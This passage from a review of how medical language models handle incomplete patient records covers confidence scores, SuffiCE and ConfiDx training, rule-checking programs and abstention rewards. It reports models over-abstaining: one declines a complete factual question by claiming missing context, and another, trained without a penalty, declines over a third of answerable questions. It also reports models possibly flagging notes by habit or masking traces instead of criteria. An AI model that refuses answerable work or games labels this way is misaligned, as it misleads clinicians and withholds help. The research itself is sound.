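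The 90% guarantee holds on average across patients, not for each patient or each kind of disease, and it depends on new patients resembling the calibration cases. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% coverage with three models and estimated the probabilities from 20 samples per question.

| Model | Sets containing the right answer | Average number of answers in the set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
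| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |

Llama-3.1-70B's shortfall on about 870 test questions is too large to be due to chance. The calibration questions came from a different part of the dataset and probably differed from the test questions in a way that affected the result. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B met the target overall but reached only 86.2% in infectious diseases. A hospital that calibrated the method on one department's patients could not assume the guarantee would hold in another.

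A set with one diagnosis can also lack the evidence needed for a confident diagnosis. If the model had given heart attack a probability of 0.90, the other three diagnoses would have dropped out of the set, even though nobody had imaged the patient's heart.

### The same unsupported diagnosis every time

Sampling can reveal uncertainty only if an unsure model gives varying answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases where it doesn't. They asked models general-knowledge and science questions and picked out the errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. For right answers versus repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

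This failure follows from the method itself, because entropy is lowest when every sample agrees, so a repeated error gets the highest possible confidence. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Comparing different models may help, since Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

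Reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else about the models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of ten-option questions, the chance of a match rose from 59% to 77%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so agreement between answers was still of some use, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by asking again and comparing answers.

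Neither study used patient records, but the mechanism applies directly to missing evidence. If a model always assumes that enough of the four missing blood results are normal for the man with pancreatitis, all ten samples will be "not met", and their agreement would show only how consistently the model makes that assumption.

Agreement among samples can mislead even when the diagnosis is right. Suppose the patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, and a model answers "heart attack" ten times out of ten both before and after her angiogram. The entropy is 0 both times, although only the record with the angiogram result confirms the diagnosis. Sampling answers to "Does this record meet the criteria?" would at least address the right question, but the samples could still agree only because they share an assumption.

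*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's confidence changes as it sees more of a case. The study compared 27 ways of measuring confidence on 583 cases, giving models between 1% and 100% of the information in each. Methods based on token probabilities or agreement were unstable. Some methods in which the model states its confidence as a number did better on two sets of consultations but clearly worse on exam cases.

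Ren and colleagues propose an alternative, MedConf, which looks up the typical findings of the disease the model has named. The model then marks each finding as supported by the patient's information, contradicted by it or missing, and MedConf combines these marks into a weighted score. With Llama-3.1 on one set of consultations, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. The average is a weak baseline, but MedConf also lets a doctor see which missing findings lowered the score, which AUROC does not measure. It still doesn't apply diagnostic criteria, because the weighted score can be high even when a required finding is absent.

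### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Li and colleagues define sufficiency by how often a model gets the answer right, and they based a training method called SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation) on that definition. The method produces a confidence score before the model gives any diagnosis, so that a low score can prompt a request for more tests.

Training starts with several versions of one patient's record. Each version contains the patient's history plus a different selection of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. The model answers ten times from each version, and the share of correct answers, p̂, becomes the target for that version.

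A copy of the model then sees the same version and a question: is the information sufficient to answer correctly? It can reply A, to answer now, or S, to seek more information. Li and colleagues don't wait for the reply. They read the raw scores the model gives to the two letters, ℓ_A and ℓ_S, and convert them to a confidence:

c = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_S))

Training adjusts the copy to reduce the loss

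L = −p̂ ln c − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − c)

which is lowest when c equals p̂. If the model is right in 4 of 10 answers, a confidence of 0.40 gives a loss of 0.67, while a confidence of 0.99 gives 2.77. The known diagnosis is needed to compute the target during training, but not afterwards.

Li and colleagues want the confidence to meet two criteria. It should be calibrated in the ordinary sense, so that records with a confidence of 0.7 have an average success rate of 0.7. It should also change by as much as the success rate does when evidence is added or removed.

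One of their cases shows why the second is needed. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has not passed his first stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Evidence in the record | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
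| History, X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The average success rate over the five records is 0.60. A model that gave 0.60 for all of them would be perfectly calibrated on this case, but its confidence would not help decide whether to order a biopsy. Li and colleagues prove that the total squared error splits into the error in each case's average and the error in how confidence changes between versions of the case. Calibration does not limit the second part. If the model always gave 0.60, the second part would be 0.112, the variance of the five success rates.

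Before training, the model's confidence was nearly the same with and without the biopsy that settles the diagnosis. Training fixed most of this, but the model was still overconfident on the weakest record, the history alone, where its confidence was 0.50 and it was right only a fifth of the time.

The test closest to hospital practice used 200 emergency admissions from MIMIC, the Boston database. Each patient had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis, and the model had to choose among the four. Li and colleagues trained on 140 patients and tested on the other 60, keeping all versions of a patient's record in the same set. The results below are for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In this test, the Brier score compares the confidence with the success rate over ten answers.

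| Method | Brier score | AUROC | Correlation between changes in confidence and in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of A or S, untrained | 0.219 | 0.686 | 0.320 |
| Asking for a probability | 0.131 | 0.686 | 0.247 |
| Choice of A or S, rescaled | 0.124 | 0.686 | 0.296 |
| SuffiCE | 0.105 | 0.844 | 0.474 |

Most of the improvement in the Brier score required no new ability. Kimi's average success rate on the test records was 0.82, so a constant confidence of 0.82 would have scored at most 0.148 (0.82 × 0.18), well below the untrained score of 0.219. Kimi's confidence was too low, and Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the confidence scores to fit the training cases, corrected this and lowered the Brier score to 0.124.

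However, rescaling keeps the records in the same order, so it could not raise the AUROC. SuffiCE raised it to 0.844, which means it learned something about which records Kimi could answer from. The correlation in the last column also improved, but only to a moderate 0.474, and the confidence still often moved by the wrong amount when the evidence changed.

These gains depended on training with incomplete records. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B only on complete MIMIC records for the same number of steps, its AUROC was 0.745, compared with 0.819 for SuffiCE. A model can learn from complete records which patients are difficult to diagnose, but those records contain no examples of how a missing test changes its chance of being right.

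The calibration did not carry over to new kinds of case. Qwen3.5-9B trained on exam cases ranked the MIMIC records better than the untrained model did (AUROC 0.746 against 0.689), but its Brier score was worse (0.167 against 0.124) because training had fitted its confidence to the lower success rate on the exam cases. A hospital using such a score would need to recalibrate it on its own patients.

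### Likely to be right, with the criteria unmet

SuffiCE learns to predict success, and a model can succeed without the evidence that the criteria require. Kimi's success rate of 0.82 is an average over all the test records, including those without imaging or blood tests. With only four diseases to choose from, a typical history of pain that moves to the lower right of the abdomen may be enough to pick appendicitis. A confidence of 0.95 for a record with that history could be well calibrated, even though no scan has confirmed the disease and the pain has many more than four possible causes in practice.

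Conversely, a record may meet the criteria while the model lacks the knowledge to recognise the disease. SuffiCE will probably then give a low score and recommend seeking more information, even though the record already contains everything the criteria require. Li and colleagues' results show how much the score depends on the model, with average success rates on the exam cases ranging from 0.44 for Qwen3.5-4B to 0.71 for Kimi K2.6.

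The score is therefore suited to deciding whether a particular model should answer yet. It cannot document a diagnosis, because a doctor who reads "0.95" does not learn which criteria the patient meets or which findings meet them. Li and colleagues did not label their records against diagnostic criteria, so nobody knows how often a high SuffiCE score accompanies unmet criteria. Clinicians could find out by applying written criteria to the same 360 test records and counting the undetermined ones that score above 0.9.

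## Training a model to check the criteria

SuffiCE trains a model to predict whether it will answer correctly. ConfiDx is instead trained to judge whether a record establishes a disease, using labels based on diagnostic criteria. Zhou and colleagues started from the same four 70-billion-parameter models that they had tested without further training. LLaMA-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B are general-purpose models, while BioLLaMA-70B and Med42-70B specialise in medicine.

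### What the model practises

Each training example has a note, an instruction and the correct answer, and each of the four subtasks has its own instructions. For the acute liver failure note, the model has to name the disease, list the three findings that support it, label the information "insufficient", and say that evidence on "no prior history of cirrhosis" is missing. Answers like these show which findings count towards each disease, so the model can learn the criteria from them.

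Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would take a great deal of memory, so Zhou and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the correction. Zhou and colleagues set r to 8 and α to 16. Training changes only B and A. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which holds about 67 million numbers, B and A together hold 131,072, or about 0.2% as many.

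Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. For the disease and the sufficiency label, the loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the right label is "insufficient" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. At 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

Lists of findings need a different loss, because the model's list may be longer or shorter than the reference list. Zhou and colleagues used soft F1 loss, which compares the lists item by item. Their main text does not give the formula, but a common version replaces the whole-number counts in F1 with probabilities. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the liver failure note:

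| Finding | In the reference list? | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brain swelling | Yes | 0.9 |
| INR of 1.6 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Symptoms for less than seven weeks | Yes | 0.3 |
| High lactate | No | 0.5 |

The probabilities of the correct findings add up to 2.0 (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3), the wrong finding counts 0.5, and the missed share of the correct findings is 1.0 (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7). Soft F1 is then 2 × 2.0 / (2 × 2.0 + 0.5 + 1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the model raises the third probability from 0.3 to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.17. Ordinary F1 would change only when a finding entered or left the list, so smaller improvements in the probabilities would not affect it.

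### Familiar diseases, new diseases and a second hospital

The false-alarm rates in this table come from recall and F1, by the same formulas as before.

| Test notes | Recall on incomplete notes | F1 | False-alarm rate (derived) | Missing evidence named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, familiar diseases, best model | 0.658 | 0.709 | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Boston, familiar diseases, weakest model | 0.594 | 0.644 | 0.25 | 0.214 |
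| Minnesota, familiar diseases, average | 0.497 | 0.569 | 0.25 | 0.162 |
| Boston, held-out diseases, average | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.42 | 0.142–0.187 |

(The last cell gives a range because the published average, 0.142, is also the lowest of the four models' scores.)

Specialising in medicine gave no clear advantage. DeepSeek-R1-70B did best on familiar diseases and BioLLaMA-70B did worst.

In *The value of doubt*, a commentary on the study, Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) credit the training with making models more useful to doctors. The scores support this claim for familiar diseases. But on held-out diseases, the trained models flagged about 47% of the incomplete notes and about 42% of the complete ones, so a flag carried almost no information about whether a note was incomplete. With only 409 notes, the five-point gap has a margin of error of about ten points for a single model, so its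 true ability to tell the notes apart could be anywhere from none to modest.

Zhou and colleagues describe the models' performance on unseen diseases as fairly robust, citing the rise in recall from 0.046 to 0.471. Most of that rise seems to come from the models flagging notes of all kinds more often. The derived rate treats the average of four models as one model, but that is unlikely to hide a large ability.

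Performance at the Minnesota hospital was in between. Recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by about 25 points, compared with 34 to 46 points in Boston. The Minnesota notes covered familiar diseases, but their style and the mix of diseases were new.

### Flagging a gap and naming it

The trained models named the missing evidence much less often than they flagged incomplete notes for a familiar disease. Wrong diagnoses may explain much of this difference, because a model that names the wrong disease will usually also be wrong about what evidence is missing. Training raised diagnostic accuracy by more than 68.3% in relative terms, from 20–22% to at least 33–37%.

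If accuracy was close to that minimum, the models named roughly two-thirds of the gaps they could have named given their diagnoses. The ratio is similar for DeepSeek-R1-70B on held-out diseases, where it named the right disease in 29.4% of notes and scored 0.187 for missing evidence. The low scores for naming gaps are therefore weaker evidence of superficial learning than they first appear.

On held-out diseases, the models flagged incomplete notes as incomplete more often than they named the right disease. If they diagnosed incomplete notes as accurately as complete ones, at least 18% of the incomplete notes received a correct flag but a wrong diagnosis. The models probably flagged those notes without applying the criteria that made them incomplete.

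### Criteria, traces of deletion, or habit

A trained model could be checking the criteria or detecting traces that masking leaves in a note. It could also have learned to answer "insufficient" about half the time, matching that answer's share of the training labels.

Habit alone could explain nearly all the results on held-out diseases, but not those on familiar diseases, where the models flagged incomplete notes much more often than complete ones.

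The held-out results are also evidence against the models relying on the simplest kind of trace, such as an empty heading or a gap in a numbered list, which looks the same whatever the disease. If the models had used such marks to flag notes in Boston, and Zhou and colleagues masked the held-out notes in the same way, the models should have flagged those notes too.

These results are less clear evidence against criteria checking. A model that names the wrong disease and then checks its criteria faithfully will often find them unmet, even in a complete note. This would produce many false alarms on unfamiliar diseases, as happened here. But these models were also wrong about many familiar diseases, where they raised only half as many false alarms, so faithful checking can't fully explain the results.

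The remaining explanation is that the models learned something separately for each of the 12 familiar diseases. They may have learned the criteria, or they may have learned what a typical note for each disease contains, so that a heart attack note without a troponin result looks odd. A model that learned typical notes instead of the criteria would do well on this test but could fail when a doctor records the evidence in an unusual way, or when new criteria replace the old ones.

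In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained models on a tenth of the notes, about 1,700, repeated to match the size of the full set.

| Training notes | Recall on incomplete notes | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the notes, used as they are | 0.147 | 0.239 |
| A tenth of the notes, repeated to full size | 0.533 | 0.278 |
| All notes | 0.594–0.658 | At least 0.33–0.37 |

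Training repeatedly on the same patients raised recall most of the way to its final level. Diagnosis improved much less and apparently needed more varied cases. So the models could learn to flag notes from relatively few examples, if trained on them enough times.

This fits the idea that the models learned a simple trace or a habit. But the list of criteria for 12 diseases is short, and 1,700 notes average about 140 per disease, which could be enough to learn the criteria. Zhou and colleagues also don't report false-alarm rates for this experiment in their main text, so some of the increase may again come from the models flagging more readily.

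They also removed the subtasks from training one at a time and found that each contributed to overall performance. This supports training on all four, but a model could benefit from all four and still rely on traces. The published data don't show whether the model uses the criteria or learned expectations about notes. Testing it on notes with irrelevant deletions, and on notes that doctors left incomplete, could show which it uses.

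### Letting a program apply the rule

Another approach is to have the model read the note and a conventional program apply the criteria. For the liver failure note, the model would report three findings as present and a history of cirrhosis as unrecorded. The program would then return "undetermined" and print the criterion that led to this result. The program can't pick up traces of masking because it isn't trained on the labels.

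In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) built a system of this kind for six clinical scores, including HEART, a score for chest pain. A language model marks each item as present, absent or unknown and copies the words that support its answer. If the note doesn't contain those exact words, the program changes the item to unknown. It then calculates the range of possible scores and, if the answer is still open, requests an item that could settle it from a simulated clinician.

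The test used 1,200 invented emergency cases, half of them undetermined at the start. In the table, the unreliable clinician sometimes gives a wrong answer or none. An abstention counts as a wrong category.

| Method | Right category | Answered too early | Right category, unreliable clinician | Answered too early, unreliable clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that keeps "unknown" separate | 99.4% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
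| Same program, with missing items treated as normal | 91.2% | 40.0% | 88.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 deciding for itself | 99.6% | 0.2% | 83.5% | 2.7% |

The first two rows differ only in how the program treats missing items, so comparing them shows the harm done by assuming a normal result. That assumption also put 8.5% of patients in a risk category that was too low. With the unreliable clinician, accuracy alone would have favoured the more dangerous program, the one that assumed normal results. It gave slightly more right answers because it rarely asked anything and so rarely had to abstain.

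Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), which could ask questions and run a calculator, almost never answered too early when the clinician was reliable, so a strong recent model may need the program less than older models do. The program's advantages are that anyone can inspect its rule and that it works with a small model. It reached 99.8% with Qwen3.5-9B reading the notes. Qwen missed 17% of the negative findings in the notes but marked them as unknown, so its mistakes led to extra questions rather than wrong answers.

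Real notes were harder than the invented ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 584 published case reports, of which only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for HEART only 13% did. In 7% of the reports, reading errors put the true category outside the program's range, so the program could confidently return a wrong answer. The invented notes were easy to read, and a Claude model had written them, which may have favoured the Claude reader by about three percentage points.

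In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated reading from rule-following more directly. They gave a language model and a program the same patient data and cancer stage, and had each choose the treatment scenario that a lung cancer guideline prescribed. The model chose correctly in at most 59.5% of cases, even with the guideline's entry rules in its prompt, compared with 79.9% for the program. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the model's score slightly, to 58.3%.

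The program lost its advantage when its inputs were poor. In a full test starting from the patient's record, it agreed with the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases when given structured data, but in 24.7% when given a free-text summary and a cancer stage predicted by the model. Lu and colleagues tested treatment rather than diagnosis, and used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gap could be smaller for the strongest models.

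Someone also has to turn the published criteria into code. In *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, Kim and Wang (2025) had three models translate the World Health Organization's criteria for four mood disorders into logic programs. Without corrections, GPT-4o's program diagnosed 22 of 30 patients correctly, compared with 9 for Llama 3.2's program and 8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash's. GPT-4o's program ignored the patient's current symptoms when making the final diagnosis because the model had interpreted the phrase "history of" literally.

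After experts corrected GPT-4o's program, it diagnosed all 30 cases correctly. But the reference diagnoses also came from a logic program that Kim and Wang had checked against the manual, so the result shows that the corrected code follows the written criteria, not how well the system would work on real patients.

A more basic problem is that their sample program treats unrecorded symptoms as absent. If the data list no core symptoms for a patient, it sets the count to zero. One of the four disorders, bipolar type II, requires that the patient has never had a manic episode, so a program written this way could diagnose it in someone whose doctor never asked about mania. Moving the rule into code prevents premature judgment only if the code has a separate value for "unrecorded".

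Newer models still need help with the translation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) had two frontier models turn disease definitions into database queries. Both captured the broad logic of structured text but did much worse when they had only a diagram. Yan and colleagues blame the documentation more than the models, which is consistent with how hard it is to turn loosely worded criteria into a rule.

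A diagnostic program also needs the criteria for the right disease. If the model proposes only one disease and that disease is wrong, the program will apply the wrong criteria, however accurately it does so. Running the program on every disease in the differential diagnosis would reduce this risk and also reveal records that meet the criteria for two diseases at once.

### Rewarding justified abstention

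ConfiDx learns by imitating reference answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead writes its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training method in *TruthRL* compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question four times, twice wrongly and twice with "I don't know". *TruthRL* scores each wrong answer −1 and each "I don't know" 0, so abstaining beats the average of −0.5 and becomes more likely. If only right answers earned a point, all four would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

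But if all four answers are wrong, they all score −1 and the model again learns nothing. A model that almost never abstains may therefore rarely learn that abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites work by Jha and colleagues that found similar limits on how far models explore in open-ended tasks. *KARL* (2026) adds that fixed three-way rewards make poor use of groups that mix wrong answers with abstentions, although these groups have the most influence on learning to abstain.

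Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 medical exam questions from MedMCQA and tested it on other MedMCQA questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% |

With a penalty of 10, the model declined almost every question. Without this training, stating a penalty in the prompt had little effect. Raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed the abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%.

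The trained models tended to decline harder questions, but not very precisely. The model trained without a penalty was right 37.6% of the time on questions that the model trained with a penalty of 1 usually declined, compared with 50.1% overall. More importantly for diagnosis, this training rewards a model for recognising the limits of its own knowledge but does not teach it to recognise that a patient's record is incomplete.

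An example from *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a model can mistake its own lack of knowledge for missing information in the question. A trained model was asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. It chose "I don't know", explaining that the question "lacks sufficient context". The paper presents this as a correct abstention, but the question was factual and complete, and the right answer was among the options. A doctor who received such an explanation might order a test that could not help.

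*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) came closer to rewarding justified abstention. When a question lacks necessary information, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for answering "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identifies what is missing, which a second model checks against a reference. When the question is answerable, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

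They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate 4,600 example answers, then trained it with these rewards on mathematics problems. The table shows how each part affected its performance.

| Training | Abstained when it should | Also named what was missing | Abstained when it should not | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Imitation only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
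| Rewards only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Both, no penalty for unnecessary abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Imitation on a larger set | 78.4% | 63.6% | 24.1% | 47.1% |

With rewards alone, the model learned to abstain but rarely gave the right reason, because it could receive the extra 0.7 only by producing a correct explanation, which it seldom did without worked examples. The penalty for unnecessary abstention was also essential. Without it, the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

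Liang and colleagues conclude that rewards offer the best overall balance. Their results support this for answerable questions, but imitation on a larger set of examples was better at separating the two kinds of question. It produced a gap of 54 points between justified and unnecessary abstentions, compared with 48 for the model that was also trained with rewards. A developer who mainly wants a reliable "insufficient evidence" flag might therefore do as well with more examples like ConfiDx's as with reinforcement learning.

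*TrustMed-RL* (2026) uses rewards to train a model for diagnosis, but it deals with corrupted evidence rather than missing evidence. The model earns 0.90 for detecting corruption and correctly identifying its type, or 0.65 if it gets the type wrong. It loses 0.10 for a false alarm or for making a diagnosis after accepting corrupted images, and 0.05 for a wrong diagnosis with no investigation. Most of the reward is for detecting the corruption, whereas in *Abstain-R1* most of it is for the explanation. The *Abstain-R1* approach seems better for incomplete patient notes, because a doctor needs to know which finding to look for.

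Reinforcement learning on masked notes would still have ConfiDx's labelling problem. If a trace of the deletion predicts the label, a model that uses the trace gets the same reward for its flags as one that checks the criteria. Rewarding correct explanations weakens the incentive to take this shortcut. A rule-checking program could calculate the rewards from findings clinicians had marked, so a developer would not need another language model to judge each explanation.

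## What to do when the model says evidence is missing

When a model correctly flags a record as incomplete, the doctor still has to decide what to do next. The patient may be able to supply the missing fact, or the doctor may need to order a test. The patient may also be too ill to wait.

| Next step | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient | The patient or a relative knows the missing fact | Has she ever had cirrhosis? |
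| Order a test | The result could change the treatment, and waiting is safe | A second HbA1c for someone without symptoms |
| Treat while uncertain | Waiting is more dangerous than unneeded treatment | Restoring blood flow when the ECG shows ST elevation |
| Refer | Someone else has the equipment or expertise | Suspected Takotsubo at a clinic without angiography |

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) similarly lets a model respond to the same evidence by deciding, asking for more or deferring. If it asks, it receives hidden facts about that patient, whereas some other systems search the medical literature.

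### Treating before the criteria are met

Doctors can be right to treat a disease they haven't established. Suppose treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and causes a harm H to one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treating is better than not treating by an average of

pB − (1 − p)H

This is above zero when

p > H / (H + B)

The ratio on the right is the treatment threshold. If the harm is 1 and the benefit is 4, the threshold is 0.2, so a doctor with no further test available should treat a patient who has a 30% chance of the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example of a disease with a low threshold, because it can kill quickly. The threshold for giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion is high, because the treatment is so toxic.

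Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this threshold in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of testing first, which replaces the single threshold with two. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas. For a test with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, they are:

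- testing threshold = (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se·B]
- test-treatment threshold = Sp·H / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)B]

The doctor should neither test nor treat below the first threshold, test and follow the result between the two, and treat without testing above the second. With the same harm and benefit and a test that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, the thresholds are about 3% and 69%. If a patient has a 75% chance of disease, even a negative result leaves a 25% chance, which is still above the 20% needed to justify treatment. The test can't change the treatment, although the criteria may still require the test. The formulas leave out the cost and danger of the test itself, which can be a reason not to test even between the thresholds.

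Tuberculosis shows how much the patient's condition matters. Cultures take a long time and some patients can't produce sputum, so doctors often have to decide without proof. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors chose what to do for invented patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The researchers derived these thresholds from the doctors' choices and the accuracy of a rapid genetic test:

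| Hospital patient | Treatment threshold if no test is available | Test if the probability is | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 79.6% | 8.2–97% | 97% |
| Unstable | 3.4% | 0.08–23% | 23% |

At a 50% probability, these doctors would test the stable patient and treat the unstable one immediately, even if both records lacked the same result.

Doctors' stated thresholds for treatment can also differ greatly from calculated ones. Most said they would not treat tuberculosis until its probability reached 20–50%, while calculations from the harms and benefits put the threshold at about 2–3%. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues consider is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by unjustified treatment than to one caused by untreated disease. A warning of insufficient evidence might make such doctors wait even longer, so it should not read as advice to withhold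 treatment.

When it is safe to wait for a test result, the benefit in the formula should be the benefit of treating now rather than after the result. Patient A, with one HbA1c of 7.0% and an assumed 85% chance of diabetes, loses little by waiting a week for a second test. If treating her now has a benefit of only 0.1 against a harm of 1, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Her 85% chance is below that, so she should have the test first.

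These calculations need a probability of disease, which an "insufficient evidence" flag does not give. A confidence score such as SuffiCE's estimates how often the model's answer is right, so a doctor would have to check it on similar patients before using it as a probability of disease.

### Whether models ask for what is missing

Early tests found that models rarely asked for missing information and used the answers badly. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, turned exam questions into conversations. The model being tested started with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could question a second model that held the full record. These are GPT-3.5's results on the US exam questions:

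| What GPT-3.5 could use | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and main complaint | 45.6% |
| The same, with the option to ask questions | 42.2% |
| The same, with a confidence check before each answer | 50.2% |
| The full record | 55.8% |

In most cases, none of the models produced any questions. GPT-3.5's questions were often repeats or requests for facts that the record did not contain. But after the researchers removed the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, GPT-3.5 did 2.3 percentage points better than with the initial information alone. It therefore had trouble using the information as well as obtaining it.

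For the confidence check, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down its reasons, and the researchers averaged three ratings. If the average fell below a chosen level, the model had to ask a question. In one case, it wrote that the patient had not mentioned any liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. Showing these reasons to the part of the system that wrote the questions improved accuracy further.

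More recent work measures the questioning separately from the diagnosis. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, measured how much of the necessary evidence each of ten models obtained from a simulated patient. Models that were good at diagnosis were not necessarily good at collecting evidence, which limited their performance. *KlinikeBench* (2026) contains 333 tasks written by clinicians. It also scores whether the model asked the questions the case required, so a model that guesses the right diagnosis without asking them can lose marks.

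*AIPatient Arena* (2026) examined 190 conversations in which the model had gathered enough information. Diagnosis scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher in these than across all conversations, while medication safety scores were nearly the same. This doesn't prove that better questioning raised the diagnosis scores, because straightforward cases may be easier both to ask about and to diagnose.

Models from late 2026 may be much better at questioning patients. In Vera Zúñiga's test of clinical scores, Claude Opus 5.5 almost never answered too early when it could question a reliable clinician. However, that task came with a written rule that showed which facts mattered, and an open-ended consultation has no such rule.

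Without such a rule, a system has to choose its next question another way. *MedClarify* (2026) describes choosing the question that should most reduce the entropy of the possible diagnoses. Suppose a model gives the patient with chest pain a 70% chance of a heart attack and a 30% chance of Takotsubo, an entropy of 0.61. Suppose also that 20% of heart attack patients and 60% of Takotsubo patients report a recent emotional shock. (These figures are invented.)

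| Answer to "Have you had a recent shock?" | Chance of this answer | Heart attack | Takotsubo | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 32% | 44% | 56% | 0.69 |
| No | 68% | 82% | 18% | 0.47 |

The average entropy afterwards is 0.54, so the expected gain is about 0.07. A "yes" would leave the model less certain. An imaging test that always separated the two diseases would gain the full 0.61, but it carries risks that a question does not. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists others that learn to account for costs.

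The most informative question may also leave some diagnostic criteria unmet. If a model already assigns the disease a 99% probability, a required test is expected to add almost no information, but the record is incomplete without it. To complete a diagnosis, the system has to choose questions that address the unmet criteria.

### Patients who leave out details

The simulated patients in these tests answer from a written record, but real people may not know which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain them and what care to seek. Participants were given GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

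When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Participants who used a model were about as good as the control group at choosing the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

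Missing details explain part of this gap. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the first message gave only partial information in 16. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant apparently withheld information to test the model.

A larger loss came after the models replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, roughly 26 points lower than when they worked alone, and participants' final answers were at least another 30 points lower. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, only 34% of them relevant, and participants were hardly better at picking out the relevant ones. Better questions from the model could help with the first loss, but the second requires a clearer answer.

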